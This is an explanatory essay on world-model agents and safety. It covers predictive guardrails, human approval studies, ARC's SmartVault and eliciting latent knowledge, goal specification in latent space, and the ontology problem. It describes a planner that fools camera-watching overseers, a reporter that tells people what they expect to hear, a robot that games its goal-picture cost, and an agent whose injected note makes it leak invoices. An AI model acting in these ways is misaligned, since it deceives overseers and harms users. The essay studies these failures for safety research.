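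Both systems use a language model to judge the predictions, but a person could read the same predictions. An example from SeerGuard's training data suggests that a person would be needed when the judgement depends on what the user intended. The task is to buy a white T-shirt, the agent proposes to press the checkout button, and the correct label is "unsafe" because the payment is unauthorised. A user who had just asked for the T-shirt might well disagree, and she knows whether she meant to authorise the payment, which the model can only infer.

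#### How accurate the predictions are

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examined whether these guardrails work for the reason their designers give. They tested four language models as agents on digital office work and simulated household tasks. Each agent worked without predictions, with predictions available on request, or under a compulsory check that blocked actions predicted to have bad results.

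In the digital tasks, the compulsory check raised all four agents' safety scores by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100, but it used about six times as much text processing as working without predictions. Optional predictions made two of the four agents less safe in these tasks. In the household tasks, the compulsory check raised the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe from 20% to 33% for one agent and lowered it for the other three.

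The predictions were weakest where they matter most for safety. Zhao and colleagues found that models could be accurate overall and still miss many risky actions. This can easily happen when risky actions are rare. If five actions in 100 are dangerous, a model that never gives a warning is right 95% of the time. Several models also missed many more risks when they had to predict further ahead. In *False Prophets*, Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) found that text-based world models often made wrong predictions on a security benchmark.

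Zhao and colleagues then replaced the predictions with irrelevant text. One agent's safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while its task completion score fell by 10.5. When they reversed the predictions, the agent scored 90.1 for safety but only 13.7 for task completion. Some of the apparent benefit of prediction may therefore come from interrupting the agent, since an agent that does very little does little harm. A good safety score alone does not show that a person could rely on the predictions.

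Accurate forecasts can also fail to improve decisions. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents an exact copy of their environment to try out actions in. Some agents hardly used it, and others misread the results or ignored them in favour of their own reasoning. People may do better, but they too have to interpret forecasts correctly.

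### What people notice when they approve an action

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A malicious note in one of the documents leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless unless the user knows how the agent made the file.

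In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Each volunteer saw the requests presented in one of four ways.

| What the person saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
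| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the stated consequence is that the agent would send the auditor an attachment containing material from the full invoices. The volunteers decided faster with the statement of the consequence than with the log. They also approved fewer harmful requests, but with only 20 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance. After adjustment, the plausible range is from 19.7 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 more. Most of the improvement came simply from giving people the relevant facts.

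These statements came from a record of what the agent had done, and the study assumed that they were correct. A world model would have to predict the consequences and would sometimes be wrong. Even with correct statements, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 harmful requests with the statement and the same number with the log.

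Real users would also see far fewer harmful requests. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them, as people do with cookie notices. At 33 seconds each, 200 requests a day would take almost two hours, so users would be strongly tempted to skim.

Supervision still has some value. In 14 of the 16 tasks in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people were less likely to fall for manipulative screen designs when they supervised an agent, often because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen.

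Reviewing whole plans would take less time than reviewing every action. The software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) did little real-time monitoring, but they set limits in advance and planned the work with their agents. However, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in its details. On LeCun's trip to Paris, a person who approves "get to the airport" has not seen the step that puts the agent in front of a car. A more detailed plan would show that step but take longer to read.

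### The diamond in the SmartVault

A prediction can be accurate, clear and timely and still leave out the fact that matters. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, centers on an example of this.

An AI system operates the SmartVault, a vault that protects a diamond and has too many moving parts for people to operate themselves. The system's world model predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and its planner looks for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. One such plan lets a thief put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera and take the real one. The model predicts the footage accurately, but the footage shows a diamond on its stand, so a person who watches it will approve the plan. As with an automated check, letting the planner retry until people approve makes such a plan more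 likely to get through.

The world model may still contain the missing fact, because it might have to represent the thief, the screen and the empty stand to predict the footage correctly. The Alignment Research Center therefore asks whether engineers could train a second network, called a reporter, to read the world model's latent state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

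The obvious way to train the reporter is to reward it for matching people's answers about many scenes. A reporter could do well either by translating what the world model represents or by working out what a person watching the footage would believe.

| What happens | What people answer | A reporter that translates | A reporter that predicts people's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its stand | Yes | Yes | Yes |
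| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a screen that shows it | Yes | No | Yes |

If the training scenes resemble only the first two rows, both reporters get a perfect score, so the score doesn't favour the one that translates. If some scenes resemble the third row, people's mistaken answers favour the reporter that predicts beliefs. After training, that reporter would give people reassuring answers when they needed a warning. Bengio's Predictor has a similar problem on subjects where it learns mostly from what people have said.

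More cameras and more careful judges would help against simple tricks. But a reporter could learn to predict the beliefs of careful judges too, and a better planner might find a trick that fooled all the cameras. The Alignment Research Center also considered penalising slow reporters, because working out what a person would believe takes computation. The penalty fails if the world model's representation of the vault is so unfamiliar that translating it takes even more computation. The center did not find a method that would work in every case it could imagine, but a method could fall short of that very demanding standard and still work for the networks engineers actually train.

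#### Later attempts to read a model's knowledge

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find true answers without using human answers. Their method searches a language model's internal numbers for a pattern that behaves like truth. If the pattern gives a statement a probability of 90%, it should give the opposite statement 10%. Across ten sets of questions, this was 4% more accurate on average than asking the model directly. But a person's beliefs can be just as consistent, so the method could instead find the model's prediction of what a person would think.

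In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever a prompt mentioned someone called Bob. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations could often still recover the right answer. The best method closed 89% of the performance gap between truthful and untruthful prompts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it.

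This is encouraging because it shows that a network can hold a correct answer in a readable form even when its output is wrong. But the researchers created the errors themselves and knew the right answers, so they could tell when the method worked. In the SmartVault, people wouldn't know which reporter they had.

### Turning latent states into something people can read

The reporter's task is harder with the kind of world model LeCun prefers, which deliberately discards detail and predicts a vector. A person can't tell from that vector that a knife is near a child, so someone has to add a decoder, a network that turns latent states into pictures, words or measurements.

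Rahtz and colleagues used a world model that had a decoder from the start. The decoder held 28 million of the model's 50 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Training compared the decoded images with real ones, so the latent states had to keep the information needed to draw the scene. A JEPA's latent states don't have to keep that information, and a decoder added later can recover only what the encoder kept.

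When the latent state lacks information, a decoder may fill the gap with something plausible. Suppose the state doesn't record whether a glass is cracked. A decoder trained mostly on images of whole glasses will probably draw a whole one, and the person won't be able to tell from the picture that this part is a guess. Rahtz and colleagues ran into a related problem in the arenas with dangerous blocks. If the blocks were out of sight in the first image, the world model put them in arbitrary places, so the researchers had to start the agent where it was likely to see them.

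The opposite error is also possible, where the latent state records the crack but the decoder fails to draw it. The planner's cost then depends on information the person never sees.

Describing predicted consequences in text avoids some of these difficulties. Yu and colleagues chose text for SeerGuard because safety on a phone depends more on what an action does than on how the next screen looks. A person can judge "The payment page opens" more quickly than a predicted image. But a description also leaves things out, and the person depends on the model to include the details that matter.

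Decoders are easiest to trust for quantities that instruments can measure. Engineers could train one to report the distance between a robot's arm and the nearest person, using a depth sensor instead of human judgment to supply the correct answers. They could then compare its forecasts with later measurements. They could also train the encoder to preserve information about that distance, although they would have to decide in advance which details people will need.

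## How objectives are specified over learned latent states

A planner can score a latent state with a function that turns the state's numbers into a single cost or reward. Engineers can build this function without knowing what each number means. They can measure the state's distance from an encoded picture of the goal, train a network to predict reward, or train a network on examples that people have labelled.

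### Distance to a picture of the goal

The simplest objective needs no training of its own. It is the one in DINO-WM, the distance between the predicted final state $s_T$ and the latent state $s_g$ of a goal picture $x_g$:

$$C(s_T)=\lVert s_T-s_g\rVert^2,\qquad s_g=\mathrm{Enc}(x_g)$$

The cost adds up the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two states.

Zhou and colleagues tested DINO-WM on 50 pairs of starting points and goals in each of four simulated tasks. It succeeded 98% of the time in a maze, 96% at going through a door in a wall, and 92% at moving a two-jointed arm into a given pose. It succeeded 90% of the time in Push-T, where a small round pusher has to slide a T-shaped block into position. Every Push-T goal could be reached in 25 simulator steps. Making one plan took 53 seconds, with 100 candidate sequences in each of ten rounds.

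DINO-WM's latent state contains about 75,000 numbers, which slows its planning. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a JEPA that represents each image with 192 numbers and plans up to 48 times faster, in under a second. The model plans 25 simulator steps ahead and carries out the whole plan before making another. It did better than DINO-WM on Push-T and slightly worse on a task where a simulated robot arm had to move a cube.

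The same method also works on real robots. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a world model called V-JEPA 2-AC. Its cost adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones:

$$C(s_T)=\lVert s_T-s_g\rVert_1$$

The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, using one ordinary camera and no further training. In three reaching tests, the robot's hand came within 4 cm of the position shown in the goal image. The robot replanned after every action, and the researchers limited each movement to about 13 cm because the training data contained few larger ones.

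#### What a picture can't express

A goal picture specifies details that the user doesn't care about. In Push-T, for example, both the pusher and the block have to end up where the picture shows them. A user who only wants the block moved can't say so with a single picture.

These extra details can change which plan the planner selects. Suppose a table-clearing robot's latent state had two numbers, each between 0 and 1: the share of dishes still on the table and the brightness of the room. The owner photographed the clear table at noon, when the brightness was 0.8, but the robot works in the evening, when it is 0.2. If the robot clears every dish, the squared distance from the goal is $0.6^2 = 0.36$. If it clears half of them and spends the rest of its time switching on lamps until the brightness matches, the squared distance is $0.5^2 = 0.25$. The planner minimizes this distance, so it selects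 the second plan. A designer could fix this example by giving brightness a weight of zero, but in a real latent state, brightness may affect thousands of numbers that also encode other things.

The picture also doesn't specify how the robot should get there. A plan that carries a knife past a child's face can end in exactly the scene the user photographed. Users can add pictures of intermediate steps, as Assran and colleagues did when their robot had to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere. The planner worked towards a picture of the object in the gripper for four steps, a picture of it near its destination for ten, and a picture of the final position for four. This gives the user some control over the route, but someone has to produce each picture, and the planner can still take any route between them.

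Prohibitions are especially hard to express in pictures. A photograph of an unhurt child in a kitchen also shows where she is standing. The robot could lower its cost by moving her back there, and a picture without the child would be worse.

Distance can also be a misleading measure of progress. If the goal is behind a wall, an agent may have to move away from the goal to reach the door. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead might stay by the wall because every short plan towards the door increases the cost. A learned cost can avoid this by estimating how much work remains.

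### Learned reward predictors

Reward predictors let designers express more than a picture can. During training, a program or a person gives each recorded step a reward, and a network $\hat R$ learns to predict that reward from the latent state and the action. The planner then looks for the action sequence that maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,\hat R(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^T\,\hat V(s_T)$$

Here $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight, and $\hat V$ is the critic's estimate of the reward that will follow the plan. TD-MPC2, a widely used planning agent, chooses actions roughly this way. Dreamer agents instead use their reward predictions to train a policy.

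A designer can reward or penalise anything that a program can compute from the training data, including events that happen before the task is finished. For example, a kitchen robot could lose 100 points for each dish it breaks and a few points each time it grips something too hard. The program can read the number of broken dishes directly from a simulator, but in a real kitchen a sensor or a person would have to count them.

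TD-MPC2's newest results depend heavily on whether it can practise. In May, the LeWorldModel team published *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs different world models on the same data and tasks. The team let TD-MPC2 practise on nine simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure walk. On seven of the nine, its average reward was higher than that of Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement learning method without a world model. Most of the differences were small, but on the humanoid task TD-MPC2 averaged 749 points and Soft Actor-Critic 543.

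When TD-MPC2 learned only from a fixed set of recordings, it succeeded in 12% of Push-T attempts and 4% of attempts to move a cube. Maes and colleagues suspect that it chose actions unlike those in the recordings, for which its world model made bad predictions. A plot of its latent states supports this, because the sequences it produced soon drifted away from the training data, unlike those of expert demonstrations.

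A reward predictor can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a robot's recordings contain grips of 2 to 10 newtons, and firmer grips earned more reward because the robot dropped fewer cups. The network might predict an even higher reward for a grip of 60 newtons, which would crush the cup. If the robot could practise, it would break a cup, receive a low reward and correct the prediction. Breaking cups to learn is acceptable, but injuring people to learn is not. ReQueST avoids some of this harm by having people judge events generated by its world model, but only for events that the model can generate realistically.

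Training a world model to predict rewards can also determine what information its latent state contains. Zhou and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 without rewards, then used their world models to plan towards goal images. TD-MPC2 failed every attempt at all four tasks. DreamerV3, which could still learn by reconstructing images, succeeded every time in a maze and a room with a wall, and 30% of the time in Push-T. Zhou and colleagues attribute TD-MPC2's failure to the lack of rewards, which made it hard for the model to learn useful latent states.

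### Scorers trained on labels

As in ReQueST, engineers can collect people's labels for pictures or clips, such as "hand too close to a hot pan". They can then train a small network, called a probe, to predict the labels from the corresponding latent states. The simplest kind gives each latent state $s$ a probability $p$ of having the label:

$$p(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot s+b)}},\qquad C(s)=u\,p(s)$$

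Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and the designer chooses the penalty size $u$. Unlike a goal picture, a probe can score every step of the plan and encode a prohibition.

Assran and colleagues trained larger probes on V-JEPA 2's encoder without changing the encoder. One probe classified the actions in short videos from Something-Something v2, a dataset of people handling objects, with 77.3% accuracy. Another predicted what a person in a kitchen would do next. It scored 39.7% on its main measure, which roughly tracks how often the correct action is among the probe's top five predictions. This was 44% better than the previous best system. But a robot that has to keep a hot pan away from someone's hand needs to predict the hand's movement much more reliably than that.

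Engineers can also connect an encoder to a language model so people can ask about a scene in ordinary words. Assran and colleagues did this with V-JEPA 2 and a language model with about eight billion parameters. The combined system answered 84.0% of questions correctly on PerceptionTest, a video benchmark, but only 40.3% on TOMATO, which tests reasoning about how events unfold in time.

In principle, a planner could use such a system to ask whether anyone is about to get burned, but asking about every candidate plan would probably be too slow. LeWorldModel's planner compares 300 sequences in each of up to 30 rounds, for a total of up to 9,000. If each question took a tenth of a second, choosing one plan would take up to 15 minutes. A designer could reserve the questions for the few best plans, but then the search would have no information about burns. The answers might also be less accurate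 than in these tests, because the language model would work from predicted latent states, which contain the world model's errors, instead of real video.

Labels only cover what the labeller could see. A pan may still be hot after someone has turned off the stove, but in a video it looks the same as a cold one. If people label clips of a robot handing over hot pans as safe, the probe will learn that handing over a hot pan is safe. A probe can also learn the wrong rule from correct labels, just as a reward network trained only on red doors might learn to reward anything red.

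#### Features missing from the latent state

Labelling cannot help if the encoder has discarded the relevant feature. Maes and colleagues measured what several encoders had kept by training probes to recover physical quantities from the latent states of the simulated arm. A correlation of 1 between a probe's estimates and the true values would mean a perfect match, apart from scale.

| Quantity | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM |
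|---|---|---|
| Position of the robot's hand | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Speed of the joints | 0.386 | 0.852 |
| Horizontal direction of the hand | 0.213 | 0.917 |

LeWorldModel's latent state records where the hand is but almost nothing about which way it is pointing. If the robot were holding a knife, a probe could detect that the knife was near a person but not whether the blade was pointing at them. Maes and colleagues think DINO-WM does better because its encoder was pretrained on about 124 million varied images. LeWorldModel's encoder learned only from recordings of the task, where the hand's direction may have contributed little to predicting the next latent state.

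The low figure for speed is less serious, because a planner could estimate speed from how far the hand moves between two predicted states. Designers can work around a missing feature in this way only if they know it is missing. These probes also had unusually good training data, since the simulator supplied exact values. Training data based on human judgements would contain mistakes and disagreements.

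The form of the latent state also affects how often planning succeeds. Zhou and colleagues tried two versions of the same image network in Push-T. One represented each image with a separate vector for each of its 196 patches, and the other used a single vector for the whole image. The success rate was 90% with the patch vectors and 44% with the single vector. They think the single vector loses spatial details that the planner needs.

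But a good probe result doesn't guarantee good planning. In a simple task with two rooms, a probe could recover the agent's position almost perfectly from LeWorldModel's latent states, yet planning with LeWorldModel reached the goal less often than planning with DINO-WM. Because the latent states contained the position, Maes and colleagues suspect that the world model's predictions or the planning procedure caused the lower success rate.

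### How easily performance breaks down

Most of these success rates come from scenes similar to the training data. The May 2026 benchmark also tests systems when the scene changes. For each task, Maes and colleagues trained five systems on the same expert recordings, then tested them first under familiar conditions. PLDM is another JEPA that plans by distance to a goal picture.

| System | How it chooses actions | Push-T | Moving a cube |
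|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | Distance to goal | 94% | 72% |
| DINO-WM | Distance to goal | 92% | 86% |
| PLDM | Distance to goal | 78% | 62% |
| GCBC | Learned policy that copies experts | 75% | 84% |
| TD-MPC2 | Predicted reward | 12% | 4% |

Each figure comes from 50 attempts, so LeWorldModel and DINO-WM differ by a single attempt on Push-T. The policy that copied experts beat two of the three goal-distance planners at moving the cube.

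The next test used starting points and goals for Push-T from recordings of random movements. This alone reduced success to 50.8% for LeWorldModel and PLDM, and to 20% for DINO-WM. Tech Times described the 50.8% as performance under clean conditions, which makes the models look worse on familiar data than they are. Later tests changed one feature of the scene at a time.

| Change to the scene | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
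|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Colour of the pusher | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Size of the pusher | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Shape of the pusher | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |

Changing the background colour doesn't affect how the block moves, but it caused LeWorldModel to fail almost every time. LeWorldModel performed better on green backgrounds than on red, blue or purple ones. The normal scene contains a green marker, so Maes and colleagues suggest that the model relies on particular colour contrasts instead of the geometry of the task. Adding a few coloured squares as distractions did little harm, but performance fell quickly as their number grew.

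A robot that could detect when its model was unreliable could stop and ask for help. The benchmark results give little reason to think it could detect this from prediction error. Maes and colleagues compared the prediction errors of successful and failed attempts in four settings, with 256 attempts in each. Errors grew as the scenes became less familiar, but within each setting, successful and failed attempts had largely the same range of errors.

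An earlier experiment with LeWorldModel is consistent with this. Maes and colleagues measured the model's surprise, the gap between what it predicted and what it then observed. Surprise rose sharply when an object jumped to a new place, but a sudden change in an object's colour had no statistically significant effect. Colour changes were among those that ruined planning in the benchmark, so an alarm based on surprise might miss changes that make a robot's planning fail. Missing a colour change is harmless only if colour is irrelevant to the task.

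These are small models in simple simulations, and larger models may do better. V-JEPA 2-AC, which the benchmark did not include, worked in two unfamiliar laboratories after its encoder had learned from far more varied video. But DINO-WM did poorly in the benchmark's unfamiliar scenes, even though its encoder was also trained on a huge collection of images. Maes and colleagues think progress may require both new designs and larger scale.

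### Expressing "do not harm people"

None of the planning tasks in these experiments involved people. The nearest thing an engineer could write today is probably a limit on a physical quantity, such as

$$C=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(0,\;d_{\min}-\hat d(s_t)\big)^2$$

where $\hat d$ is a probe's estimate of the distance between the robot's arm and the nearest person, and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance allowed. With $d_{\min}$ at half a metre, the cost is zero as long as the arm stays farther away than that. The benchmark's software already includes a planner that accepts constraints of this kind, although its published tests don't use one. The engineer would still have to supply $\hat d$ and make sure that it worked after someone repainted the wall.

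Even a perfect version of this rule would only keep the robot's arm away from people. It would stop the robot from handing someone a cup of tea, but would let it leave a knife within a child's reach. Adding a rule for knives would not cover a blocked fire exit or food that a guest is allergic to. These harms don't look alike, so a probe would need labelled examples of many kinds of harm, and the latent state would have to record ingredients as reliably as hand positions.

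Many harms also occur long after the plan ends, such as an allergic reaction an hour after the agent serves food. A critic could learn to give a low score to serving that food, but only from examples or from a model that can predict allergic reactions.

A language model probably has that knowledge, and it can apply the word "harm" to cases that nobody listed. This makes language-based scorers the most promising way to express the general rule. But the scorer can only use information contained in the latent state and the world model's prediction. For now, engineers can reasonably hope to enforce a few measurable limits in places they have tested, preferably with sensors that don't depend on the learned model. None of these planners has come close to demonstrating that it can enforce a general rule against harming people.

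## What happens to an objective when the agent's concepts change

Suppose a guardrail cost uses a probe on the latent state to keep a robot's arm away from people. Engineers later retrain the encoder on new video. The new encoder represents the same scenes with different numbers, so the old probe may now track the brightness of the room, or nothing useful. The guardrail no longer keeps the arm away from people, even though nobody has edited it.

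This is an example of the *ontology problem*. An agent's ontology is the set of things its model treats as existing, such as atoms, objects or people. Designers have to find the thing they care about in a model the agent learned for itself, and then keep the objective referring to that thing as the model changes.

### The diamond maximiser

AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Diamond maximizer* (2015) asks how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky chose diamond because it has an exact physical definition, unlike most of what people value. A longer Arbital article, *Ontology identification problem*, measures diamond by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

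Even with this definition, designers may be unable to find diamonds in the agent's model. For example, an agent might learn a program that predicts its camera footage very well. The designers can interpret the predicted footage, but they don't know how the program represents the rest of the world, so they can't use the program to count diamonds. If they rewarded footage of diamonds instead, the agent could put pictures of diamonds in front of its camera.

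The Arbital article then supposes that the designers choose the model's format when they know about atoms but not nuclei. The model represents each carbon atom as an object of type 6, with a list of the atoms bonded to it. The objective counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects. Later, the agent's experiments reveal that atoms have nuclei. If it adopts a new model built from protons, neutrons and electrons, that model contains no type-6 objects, so every plan scores zero and the planner has no reason to prefer one over another. The designers would want the agent to redefine carbon as a nucleus with six protons, but according to the article nobody has a general formula for doing this.

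If the design only permits models made of indivisible atoms, the simplest remaining explanation of the experiments is that an enormous computer, itself built from indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the world outside the simulation, and its behavior in our world would be hard to predict.

An agent that gains new concepts may also find cases that its old objective doesn't settle. Carbon-14 has six protons but two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, and it forms the same bonds. Someone has to decide whether a carbon-14 diamond counts as diamond. The Arbital article compares this to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of the mental abilities that people value in each other. An agent that translates its objective into new concepts will therefore sometimes make a moral judgement. It could ask its programmers,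 but it would first have to recognise them in the new model.

One reader of the article objected that the problem comes from the toy example, which encourages designers to write a world model by hand. An agent that had learned what a programmer is from experience could relearn it the same way under new physics. Engineers can already do something like this by retraining a probe on the same labelled images whenever they change the encoder. This is a good answer for ordinary cases, but labels collected before anyone had heard of carbon-14 would not settle whether it counts.

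Practical agents would probably run into the problem long before they discovered new physics. An agent may change how it represents diamonds just to save computation, and any retraining of an encoder can change what the encoder's outputs represent.

### Translating a goal from one model to another

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) proposes a way to carry a goal over from an agent's old model to a new one. It considers models with a finite number of hidden states. In each model, the agent's action and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state, and each state determines the probabilities of what the agent observes.

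The agent has a utility $U_0(i)$ for each state $i$ of its old model, and needs one for each state $j$ of its new model. De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$, where $\phi_{ij}$ is the probability that new state $j$ corresponds to old state $i$. The new utility is then an average of the old ones:

$$U_1(j)=\sum_i \phi_{ij}\,U_0(i)$$

To find $\phi$, he also uses a map $\psi$ from the old states to the new ones. A program adjusts both maps to make this sum as small as possible:

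$$\sum_x\Big[D\big(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\phi\big)+D\big(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\psi\big)\Big]+D\big(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi\big)+D\big(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi\big)$$

$T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ contain the two models' probabilities of moving between states after action $x$, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ contain their probabilities of each observation. $D$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. (The paper's formula has a slip in the last two terms, corrected here to match its text.) The first term compares two predictions of an action's result, which should agree. One comes directly from the new model, and the other comes from translating the new model's state into the old model, predicting the result there and translating it back.

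De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the program. The third column gives the translated utilities for de Blanc's goal. The fourth gives the utilities the same map would produce if the old places had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, from left to right.

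| New place | Matching old place | Goal: right-hand end | Goal: further right is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

These answers are sensible, but other goals are ambiguous. Suppose the agent's goal had been to stand at the second place from the left. In the old corridor, that place was both one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the new corridor, the first description fits place 2 and the second fits place 3. The map gives place 2 a utility of 1 and place 3 about 0.5, because it compares only the structure of the two models, which doesn't show which description the programmer had in mind.

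De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models. Even if each of the 192 numbers in LeWorldModel's latent state could only be high or low, there would be about $6\times10^{57}$ states to match. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and that someone could assign utilities to the old states. De Blanc notes that programmers can usually do this for a model they designed, but not necessarily for one that an agent learned. The method therefore helps preserve an objective's target only after someone has found that target in the old model.

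### Values that refer to a person's own model

John Wentworth, who proposed redirecting a network's search, argues in *The Pointers Problem* that part of the difficulty comes from how people value things. People care about trees, friends and the happiness of strangers, all of which they infer from what they see and hear. Someone may want a person who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, even though they will never find out, and being tricked into believing it would not satisfy them. Such values depend on latent variables in people's own models of the world, meaning things they infer and can't observe directly.

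Some of the things a person values may not exist. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who wants ghosts to be happy. The AI may make bad predictions if it plans with the person's world model, but a better model of its own may contain nothing that corresponds to what the person values.

Many nineteenth-century doctors blamed cholera on bad air. If a city had told an AI that knew about bacteria to keep bad air out of people's homes, nothing in the AI's model would have matched the doctors' idea of bad air. The AI could have removed smells, which fits the instruction, or cleaned the water supply, which would have prevented cholera.

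In a reply to *The Pointers Problem*, Abram Demski says that the AI should learn how people would, on reflection, want it to handle the discovery that something they valued isn't real. People often make such discoveries and have views about how to adjust, so Demski says designers should not impose a general formula for matching the two models. In the cholera example, almost everyone would choose clean water once they understood the disease. Reflection may not settle how much chimpanzees matter, since people who agree on the facts still disagree about that.

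### Do different learners form the same concepts?

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* offers some hope. It holds that many kinds of learner, including people and AI systems, will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts because those concepts are useful for prediction. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of a tree. Even an alien with a very different world model could notice that the same pattern occurs in many places, and that examining one tree gives information about others.

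If the hypothesis is true, an agent that learns to predict its surroundings well should already have a concept of diamond, and designers would only have to find it. The Arbital article suggests a program that looks in the agent's model for the right structure, such as particles that each bond to four similar ones. Designers could run the program again whenever the model changed.

*Implications of automated ontology identification* asks where the information about people's values would come from if a network could learn what they care about from a small set of factual answers. The hypothesis would also partly answer this question. For trees, the structure of the world could supply most of the information, and the answers would only have to pick out the right concept. But that structure does not obviously determine whether people should count carbon-14 diamonds.

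The evidence so far is indirect. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) tested whether image networks trained without labels contain features that people use to describe photographs. Linear probes on a network trained with LeJEPA, a recent method for training JEPAs, detected nine such features with an average accuracy of 67.7%. Guessing would score 50%, and probes on a random mix of the raw pixels scored 55.5%. DINOv2, a network trained on about a hundred times as many images, scored 65.6%. These networks have learned something about the features people notice, but an objective would need far more reliable readings.

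Two networks can also keep different information about the same scene, as DINO-WM and LeWorldModel did with the direction of a robot's hand, which is a visible, physical feature. The case for natural abstractions is weakest for concepts such as harm or consent, which are much further from anything a camera records.

### A fixed cost on changing latent states

LeCun's intrinsic cost is a fixed function, but in his design it scores states produced by modules that keep learning. The encoder determines what those states represent, so training it can change what the cost penalises without changing the function.

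Some of the terms LeCun suggests would survive retraining better than others. A robot can measure its battery level and the force on its joints directly. To plan, it also needs to predict these quantities from latent states, but engineers can automatically retrain that predictor on the sensor readings. No sensor measures whether a person is in pain or enjoys the robot's company. The terms about the robot's own state might therefore stay accurate while the terms about people became less accurate.

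Engineers could avoid the drift by freezing both the encoder and the cost, and training only the world model. Zhou and colleagues froze the encoder in DINO-WM. But if the frozen encoder doesn't represent cracks in glass, the robot can never learn to notice them. Goal pictures also work fairly well after the encoder is retrained, because the new encoder can process the same picture, but it is hard to express a prohibition as a picture.

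### When a JEPA recovers the true variables

The drift would be easier to manage if different encoders learned nearly the same thing. Klindt and colleagues prove that, under strict conditions, they do. Their world has $N$ independent variables, such as the angles of a robot's joints, and an unknown process turns them into images. Each variable follows a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, and changes at random between observations:

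$$z'=\rho z+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

Here $z$ contains the variables at one observation and $z'$ at the next, $\eta$ is random noise, and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between them. LeJEPA trains the encoder to give successive observations similar latent states. To prevent collapse, it also makes the latent states as a whole follow a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. If $h(z)$ is the latent state that the encoder produces when the variables are $z$, the theorem says that

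$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(z')-h(z)\rVert^2\;\ge\;2(1-\rho)N$$

and that the two sides are equal only if $h(z)=Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. A perfectly trained encoder therefore recovers the true variables, apart from a rotation.

The proof works because nonlinear features change faster than linear ones. If $\rho$ is 0.9, a latent number proportional to one of the variables has a correlation of 0.9 between observations. The correlation is 0.81 for a latent number based on the variable's square, and about 0.73 for one based on its cube. Training favours the highest correlation, so any nonlinearity makes the score worse.

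A second theorem covers worlds with independent variables whose distributions stay constant over time and whose noise doesn't depend on the current state. The encoder is guaranteed to recover these variables up to a rotation only if they are Gaussian. With other distributions, it may learn a nonlinearly distorted version of a variable.

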